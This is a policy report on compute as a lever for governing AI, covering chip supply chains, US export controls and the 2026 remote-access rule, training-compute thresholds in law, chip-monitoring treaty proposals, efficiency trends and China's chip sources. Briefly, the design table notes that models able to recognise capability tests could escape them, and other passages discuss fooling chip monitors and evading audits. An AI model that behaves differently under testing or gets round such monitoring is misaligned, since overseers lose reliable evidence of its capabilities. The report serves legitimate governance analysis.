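Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain, and some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. Sastry and colleagues compared the supply chain with the equipment that nuclear exporters control, where each type of item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

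### From lithography machines to data centers

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, printing the designs onto silicon wafers with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Packaging plants join the processor and memory into one unit, and cloud companies install thousands of these units in data centers.

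Most of the percentages below are estimates from about 2025 collected in IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*. IAPS, an AI policy institute, favours treating compute as a strategic resource.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all, between the three |
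| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC | Most |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | 80 to 95% |
| AI supercomputing capacity, by location | United States | About 75% (China 15%, EU 5%) |

ASML, TSMC and the two largest memory makers are not American, so to control compute the United States depends on its allies and on applying its own law abroad. Its foreign direct product rule requires licences for certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The Netherlands has refused to let ASML sell EUV machines to China. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* said this would, in principle, prevent Chinese companies from making the two most advanced generations of chips.

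### American chip controls and their reversals

Congress passed the current export control law in August 2018. The first Trump administration applied it mostly to individual companies, especially the telecoms maker Huawei. In 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to any company making chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). With these measures, the administration assumed that the danger came from particular firms.

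The Biden administration made a broader forecast, betting that China could neither manage without advanced AI chips nor soon produce its own. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China in technologies such as chips was no longer enough. The United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", as The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) recounts. On 7 October the government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.

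Nvidia quickly designed chips that fell just below the limits. One limit covered how fast chips could exchange data, so the company cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for its language model.

In October 2023 officials changed what they measured. The main new yardstick was total processing performance, or TPP:

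TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number processed

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, far above the new limit of 4,800. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that the revision also covered sales to any company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the buyer operated. The revised rule rested on the assumption that officials could define a dangerous chip by its specifications and keep up with redesigns. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had less processing power but fast memory, making it well suited to running trained models. In 2024 the American government also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, believing that Chinese chipmakers could not easily replace it.

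The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 depended on the most ambitious forecast: that most of the world would accept American limits because nobody else sold comparable chips. The United States and 18 partners could buy chips freely, most other countries faced caps on their total computing power, and China, Russia and other embargoed states could buy almost none. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if training had used more than a set amount of compute, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the new Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

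The Trump administration first blocked sales of the H20 to China and then, in August 2025, allowed them in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". This is close to Hirschman's influence effect, in which a country sells to create dependence. It also contradicts Sullivan's forecast that the United States would gain by keeping China short of chips. Chinese officials took offence at Lutnick's remark and told developers to avoid the H20.

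In January 2026 the government went further and agreed to consider sales of the H200, a better chip than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. An exporter must show that the sales will not make American customers wait longer for chips, and may ship China no more than half as many of a given model as it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the official in charge argued that such sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The policy rests on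 a forecast that the United States will stay far enough ahead for a chip one generation old to be safe to sell.

At the same time, the US government was promoting exports to other countries. In March 2026 it invited companies to propose complete packages of American chips, models and software. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes this as one half of a dual-track policy of control and promotion. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* argues that export promotion should become a grand strategy, because China is offering developing countries cheaper packages built around Huawei equipment and freely downloadable models.

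### The remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in data centers abroad. The government had confirmed in May that the 2023 licence requirement applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), but a company that rents chips does not need to import any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the export limits through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

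Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. On the same assumptions as before, that many chips would take about a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years for one of 10²⁶. These companies can therefore rent enough computing power to run a service or train a modest model, but not enough at one site to compete with the largest developers. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing the work among them.

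Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster also reports that the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is American-owned.

The rule rests on a forecast that Washington can control how people use a chip long after it leaves the country. Such control depends on operators finding out who their customers are and who owns those customers. The rule applies only to suppliers with "knowledge" of a forbidden use, and the Congressional Research Service had already warned that this standard limits companies' liability.

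Congress may soon tighten the controls again. In July, legislators moved to put three export control measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). One of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

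### Thresholds in law

Besides using export controls to determine who can get compute, governments use compute thresholds to identify the models that need scrutiny. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three laws that remained in force or came later use the same approach.

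| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Publish information about the model and report serious safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
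| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", but the developer can dispute this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

These laws depend on the forecast that training compute will remain a reasonable guide to how dangerous a model could be. Compute's great practical advantage is that a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, while nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Sastry and colleagues considered compute a good rough proxy for the risk of general-purpose models, but warned that specialised models could be dangerous with much less of it. They also advised governments to review thresholds at least once a year.

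### Checking a treaty by monitoring chips

No treaty yet limits AI training, but several researchers have proposed using chips to verify one. Chipmakers would first record every advanced chip in an international registry. Inspectors would visit data centers and compare the chips there with the records. They would also need to find out what the chips had been doing, which is much harder because operators want to protect their models and their customers' data. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips could occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in training. The developer would later have to account for those fingerprints by showing how it had trained the model.

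Arms control offers a partial precedent. Researchers have designed "information barriers" that confirm enough about a warhead to verify an agreement without revealing its design. Sastry and colleagues hoped for something similar in AI, but thought that monitoring chips' workloads with existing techniques would probably be too intrusive for rival states to accept.

A simpler check, of a chip's location, may soon become American law. The Chip Security Act, another of the measures proposed for the defence bill, would require exported chips to have some means of detecting smuggling. One option is to send a chip a signal and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Another option is periodic audits. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip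 Security Act* that the version passed by a House committee does not require surprise inspections, so a data centre could move smuggled chips before the auditors arrive. The worry is reasonable, and nuclear inspectors have long had to plan for the same problem.

### Four claims that could prove false

Together, these policies rest on four separate claims about compute.

| Claim | It would be false if | Policies that rely on it most |
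|---|---|---|
| It stays necessary | Developers could build leading models with chips that anyone can buy | Export controls, treaties |
| It stays concentrated | China or others made competitive chips in large numbers | Export controls, treaties |
| It stays measurable | Developers could hide training or spread it over many small sites | Remote access rule, thresholds, treaties |
| It tracks risk | Models that used little compute could do as much harm as the largest | Thresholds, treaties |

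The need test applies to the claim that compute stays necessary, and the scarcity test to the claim that it stays concentrated. The other two claims bear on the control test, because a government that cannot measure compute, or that measures it but regulates the wrong models, gains little protection even if chips stay scarce.

Some policies are therefore riskier than others. Suppose each of the four claims has an independent 80 percent chance of holding for ten years. The chance that every claim a policy relies on will hold is then 64 percent for an export ban that relies on two and 41 percent for a treaty that relies on all four. The claims are not really independent, since a large gain in efficiency could undermine several at once, but a policy that relies on more of them is still more fragile.

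### How far chips resemble oil and uranium

IAPS compares compute with oil because both are valuable, scarce, concentrated and controllable. Oil gave the Allies a major advantage in the Second World War, and the production of the best AI chips is even more concentrated than oil production. Demand for these chips was so strong that a flagship Nvidia chip cost three times as much, after inflation, as its counterpart five years earlier. In *Digital oil*, Russell and McGravey (2025) also prefer the oil comparison to the more common nuclear one. They think the history of oil regulation is a better guide because private companies develop both chips and AI, and people use both throughout the economy.

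The comparison with oil is least helpful on how a cutoff works. An oil embargo starts to hurt as soon as stocks run low, because fuel can be burned only once. Chips can run for years, so a country that loses access to new ones keeps its existing computing power and falls behind only as others install better hardware. Buyers who expect a ban can also stock up. The Congressional Research Service notes that slow rulemaking gives them time to do this, and that China's competition authority has required Nvidia since 2020 to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply. After the American oil embargo of 1941, which IAPS uses as an example of successful control, Japan went to war and seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

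Sastry and colleagues prefer to compare chips with uranium. A state can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and a company can use chips to train a model that people put to good or bad uses. Both processes are slow and expensive and need large facilities that inspectors can watch. Sastry and colleagues see uranium as proof that governments can control a valuable technology worldwide, because decades of inspections, export controls and careful records have helped keep the number of nuclear states low.

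They acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them as they can uranium. Enriched uranium also has few uses compared with a capable model. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without repeating the training, but someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain the nuclear material. The paper also concedes that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and is not used up. The closer precedent is therefore controls on enrichment equipment, which limited the spread of centrifuges but did not stop it.

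Both comparisons fail mainly because chips are manufactured, lose value quickly and keep improving. A state cannot choose whether it has oil or uranium deposits, but a determined one can try to build its own chip industry. Oil in a reserve is as useful after twenty years as on the day it was stored, whereas a stockpile of chips would have to be small or constantly renewed. If performance per dollar continues to double every two to two and a half years, a government that stored $1 billion of AI chips could replace their computing power five years later for about $180 million to $250 million.

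Improvements in chips also make it harder to write lasting rules for them. Physics determines how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, so international inspectors have been able to use the same figure, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, for decades. But in 2023 American officials set their main limit for AI chips at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and just over two years later they were willing to consider allowing sales to China of chips with more than four times that performance. Nvidia's best chips were already well above that higher level.

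## Whether compute is staying the bottleneck

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released figures that AI developers usually keep secret. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's law applies only above that number. Kaplan added that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, although compute remained "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

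Policies based on compute work only if compute stays necessary, concentrated, measurable and a reasonable guide to risk. Kaplan's figures mainly cast doubt on whether it is a reasonable guide to risk. They may also mean that compute is becoming less necessary, depending on how fast efficiency is rising and who benefits.

### How fast efficiency is rising

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It is hard to track because most tests of AI become too easy within a year or two, so no single test covers both old and new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty:

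score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent, and a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent.

They then had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, which had grown at the same time. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation includes several sizes trained with the same recipe. The differences within a generation show what extra compute adds. Their equation was:

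capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. k averaged 0.168 across the Llama models, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. So the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of about six each year, or e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168).

That number is very uncertain. The two older Llama generations imply yearly gains of four- to fivefold, the newest implies twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the newest generation's result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that a better method helps equally at every scale, which is probably wrong.

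*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper reviewed in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, tested this assumption. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor in tiny training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. The paper estimated that all improvements from 2017 to 2025 together raised efficiency 21,400-fold (about 3.5-fold a year) for developers whose compute grew as fast as the leaders', but only 155-fold (about 1.9-fold a year) for someone who stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

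The next table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time to fall to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Compute fixed at 10¹⁸ | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 44 months |
| 3.5-fold | Compute growing with the leaders' | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 22 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
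| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, counting only the most efficient models | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |

The slowest rate applies to a developer far too small to concern regulators. A company that can already afford 10²⁵ operations would gain more from new methods, so one of the middle rows probably fits it better.

Some researchers think even these rates exaggerate what algorithms have contributed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or by at most about a third each year. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, points out that a single new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, roughly doubles efficiency. It also describes a more than tenfold gain on one test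 without using other models' outputs. The two sides disagree less than it appears, because the sceptical estimate leaves out better data and later training stages, which Ho and colleagues include. Someone trying to reproduce last year's best model can use all of these improvements.

### Why leading developers still buy more chips

Developers are buying many more chips, even if the same model needs only a sixth of the compute a year later. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing bill at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

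By a rough calculation, any one training run takes only a small share of this spending. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that puts the rental price of Nvidia's B300 at about $7.19 an hour. A B300 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost about $200 million, or half a percent of what Anthropic now spends in a year.

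Companies use the rest of their compute for experiments, generating training data, unreleased models and serving customers. Compute is therefore still the bottleneck, but the constraint has shifted from the largest training run to a company's total supply. Export controls restrict that total, while legal thresholds apply to single models.

IAPS argues that efficiency gains have never reduced the demand for compute, because developers use them to train larger models and to offer existing ones more cheaply. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, which in late 2024 matched the 2023 model GPT-4 at about a tenth of the training cost, when OpenAI already had better models. If new methods also work best at large scale, as *On the Origin* found, the developers with the most chips gain the most from them.

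This reply is convincing for the most advanced models but not for older ones, because the compute needed for any particular capability keeps falling until developers with few chips can achieve it. Controls on compute can therefore preserve a lead, but they can only delay the spread of existing capabilities.

### Can research effort replace compute?

A country short of chips might make up for it by hiring more researchers to find better methods. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is near zero, extra researchers are nearly useless without extra chips, but if it is well above one, researchers can largely replace chips.

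In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, using the staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6. A second model, which accounted for useful experiments having to grow along with the leading models, gave about zero. Suppose a company that relies equally on researchers and compute hires ten times as many researchers but buys no more chips. Its research output would rise about 4.6-fold at an elasticity of 2.6 and would not rise at all at zero. Data from four companies over ten years are too limited to decide between the two models.

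More recently, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

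The additional research effort came from AI models, which run on chips, so this does little to support the view that research effort can replace compute. Anthropic used compute to do work that people would otherwise have done, and a country without enough chips could not copy that by hiring people.

Progress in methods should slow if compute stops growing and new methods pay off mainly in ever larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects only a small effect. He thinks companies compare a new method with those of a few months earlier, when they had almost as much compute, so growth in scale accounts for little of the progress they report. He calls this a guess and asks companies to publish the data that would settle it.

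### How China gets its compute

Chinese developers get chips from domestic factories, smugglers and foreign data centers. They can also reduce the compute they need by learning from other companies' models.

Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI chips. In June 2025 the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was already making more than that and planned to produce about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. A 910C is about four-fifths as fast as Nvidia's H100. If Huawei met its plan, a tenth of the year's output could in theory complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in two months. In practice, developers have found the chips harder to use. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed and gone back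 to Nvidia's.

China could therefore probably complete a training run of the size Anthropic describes using its own chips. It cannot match the total computing power that American companies use for research and for serving customers, because Nvidia sells millions of faster chips a year. American restrictions on high-bandwidth memory further limit China's chip production.

Smuggling has added a useful but smaller amount of compute. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Renting chips in data centers abroad is easier and was mostly legal until November. The Business Times links to a report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center for Alibaba, the Chinese internet company.

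Developers need less compute if they use distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one, because the stronger model's developer has already worked out what a good answer looks like. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. American developers have since become better at preventing this.

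Both routes became harder to use in the autumn. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, in November. According to The Business Times, safeguards against distillation had already delayed it, and the new rule on rented chips could push it into 2027. Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*). It expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

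These are forecasts, and the ones about Z.AI and Moonshot come from unnamed people. Moonshot's figure is also a worst case, since the rule still lets Chinese companies rent a modest amount of compute without a licence. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the American government and American developers are acting against Chinese companies at the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of any delay the rule caused. Still, a company that could easily replace American chips would have no reason to expect its releases to take twice as long.

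### Did the controls speed up substitution?

Past embargoes gave buyers a reason to find alternatives, and some critics say the chip controls have done the same. IAPS quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who argued in 2025 that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that China would eventually have both its own advanced chips and very efficient methods.

Some evidence supports this. In November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match the performance of models with two to three trillion. Huawei also gained customers in China after Washington restricted Nvidia's sales and Chinese officials discouraged developers from buying the chips Nvidia could still sell.

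But scarcity was not necessary for efficiency, because every developer benefits from getting more out of its chips. Anthropic has tens of billions of dollars' worth of compute a year and believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). IAPS adds that if a shortage of compute were an advantage, governments would tax imports of AI chips instead of competing for them.

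The controls have probably affected chipmaking more. China had already set up a state fund to build its own chip industry in 2014, but the October 2022 controls gave Chinese developers a reason to buy Huawei's chips while these were still inferior, which subsidies had not done. Without the controls, China would still have built AI chips, but probably fewer and later. So far, this substitution has been much slower than the Dutch response to the Stevenson plan, because building a chip industry takes far longer than growing rubber trees.

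### What compute figures leave out

Developers train a language model in two main stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for good results on tasks such as writing code. For years pretraining took nearly all the compute, so it was a natural stage to measure.

Reinforcement learning has since become much more important. According to Kaplan's figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better pretraining results than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's data that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining. Epoch AI's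 *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the pace of progress to April 2024, around when developers turned to reinforcement learning.

Regulators can still count the compute used for reinforcement learning, and Anthropic included it when stating that most of its models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The compute used to run a trained model is harder to cover by law. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token, or fragment of a word. If 10,000 copies each produced 100 tokens a second for a year, they would use about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That many copies could do a great deal of research or damage, but a training threshold excludes all the compute they use.

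One response is to measure a company's total compute and how the company divides it among uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this breakdown. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want independent auditors to verify it. In their illustration, a developer uses 64 percent of its compute to improve its models and 19 percent to serve customers. Auditors would have to separate these uses, which can overlap because customers' work can become training data.

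Efficiency gains also make it easier to train models in secret. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. On the earlier assumptions about chip speed, about 760 H100s could complete that run in three and a half months. That is the most a data center can provide to Chinese companies without a licence. The chips would draw about one megawatt before cooling, about as much as many ordinary buildings use, compared with 25 or more for a 20,000-chip cluster.

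backslashN, an anonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, saw Anthropic's figures as bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring chips (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). One such proposal, Plan A, would publish new algorithms on the theory that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most harmful abilities require. He guessed that Anthropic's strongest model had used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods would reduce this to about 10²⁶. Nesov's numbers are speculative, but he is right that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, which may not include the most powerful ones. Inspectors could probably find a training run that set a new record, but they would struggle to find one that repeated a two-year-old result.

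### Does training compute still track risk?

Anthropic thinks compute is a less reliable guide to a model's capability than lawmakers expected. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone could miss some capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. Anthropic supported California's law as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵.

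That tenfold cut would offset only 15 months of progress at Ho and colleagues' central rate. A compute threshold is also most lenient on efficient developers. If two companies build equally capable models, one using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the other 5 × 10²⁵, only the first has to meet California's requirements. For this reason, McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes his support for it more credible.

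Distilled models cause a similar problem, because much of the compute behind their abilities was used to train someone else's model. Compute still separates leading models from the thousands of small ones that nobody needs to regulate, but it has become a poor way to rank the leading models or to identify all the dangerous ones among them.

No simple replacement is available. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November that developers use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years. According to Radar Digital, tests of the models' abilities showed no comparable acceleration. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would encourage developers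 to do more of it.

### Rival bottlenecks

The bottleneck could also move from chips to something else that AI needs, as it moved from uranium ore to enrichment.

Electricity is the most discussed candidate. Microsoft's chief executive said in late 2025 that his biggest problem had become a shortage of powered buildings to put chips in, rather than a shortage of chips. If a B300 and its cooling draw two kilowatts and power costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up less than 3 percent of the rental price, so developers can outbid almost any other user, as chipmakers did for helium in 2026. But they still have to wait for grid connections and power stations, which take years to build. If electricity became the main limit, the United States would lose much of its leverage, since China generates more than twice as much electricity and builds power stations faster.

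Memory and packaging are different, because both go into making an AI chip. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already bought all the memory it could make in 2026, and TSMC has struggled since 2023 to package enough chips. A shortage of either limits how many finished chips Nvidia can sell. The suppliers are in South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, so if memory or packaging became the bottleneck, bargaining power would shift among allies and China would gain none. This could also strengthen the controls, since China finds advanced memory particularly hard to make.

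Data looked like a serious limit a few years ago. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers now generate much of their training material by having models attempt problems with checkable answers, so the shortage of data increases the need for compute. This works less well for tasks whose results are hard to check.

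Skilled people remain scarce, but companies spend far less on them than on compute. IAPS cites a report that OpenAI spent nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. AI is also taking over part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at deciding which goals to pursue. If that gap persists, the bottleneck could become good judgement, which governments cannot count or stop at a port as they can with chips.

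METR found no obvious obstacle to Anthropic speeding up further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so METR's finding is weak evidence about any particular input. For now, electricity is the only rival to compute that both limits some developers and lies outside the chip supply chain.

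### A provisional score for compute

Because thresholds apply to developers regardless of where their chips come from, the scarcity test does not affect them.

| Bet | Need test | Scarcity test | Control test | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls on China | Passed so far | Passed so far for the best chips | Partly passed: Chinese developers trail by months but still compete | From October 2022 |
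| American rule on rented chips | Passed so far | Passed so far | Too early to judge | From November 2026 |
| EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Passed so far | Not needed | Passed so far, but weakening | From August 2025 |
| California threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Passed so far | Not needed | Partly failed: it missed most Claude models of 2026 | From January 2026 |

The thresholds are weakening fastest, even though they depend least on the chip market. California's was out of date within its first year because lawmakers set a fixed amount of compute, while better methods keep reducing the amount needed to reach a given capability.

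The chip controls have now lasted four years, longer than Britain's leverage over rubber did. But Huawei, like the Dutch rubber producers, had a head start. It was already selling AI chips three years before the controls began in 2022.

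## How rules can survive a change of bottleneck

A government that regulates AI now cannot know whether compute will stay decisive for three more years or for thirty. Waiting to find out is risky because some losses of control are permanent. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) ranks the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard each would be to reverse. Governments could recover if operators learned to fool the systems that monitor chips. It would be difficult to track chips again after they had spread widely, and almost impossible to undo a better algorithm or recall a dangerous model after its release. Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to advanced AI development, but the ranking is useful to any government that wants to remain able to restrain AI later.

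Four designs are available to a government that has to act before it knows.

| Design | What it measures | Who can escape it | Main cost | If compute stops being the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold that officials can update | Operations used in training | Developers of efficient or distilled models | Low: a calculation before training | Officials must keep lowering it, and it covers ever more developers |
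| Rule based on the developer | Revenue, spending or total compute | Small companies, and state laboratories without public accounts | Low: companies already keep accounts | Works as long as leading AI stays expensive |
| Rule based on capabilities | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Developers whose models recognise tests or improve afterwards | High: skilled testers are scarce | Still works |
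| Assessors inside companies | Internal models, records and practices | Any company that refuses or restricts access | Moderate: few people are qualified | Still works, and may give early warning |

### Thresholds that officials can update

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations as technology changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which needs no new law, although the European Parliament or the member states can block it.

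So far the Commission has mostly discussed updating the threshold. In 2025 MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission would brief member states that September on a plan to do so. A review was still on the Commission's list of priorities in February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

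California gave its officials less power. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. American export officials have the most freedom. They have rewritten the chip limits several times since 2022 without new legislation. This helped them respond to Nvidia's redesigns, but it also let a new administration loosen the policy.

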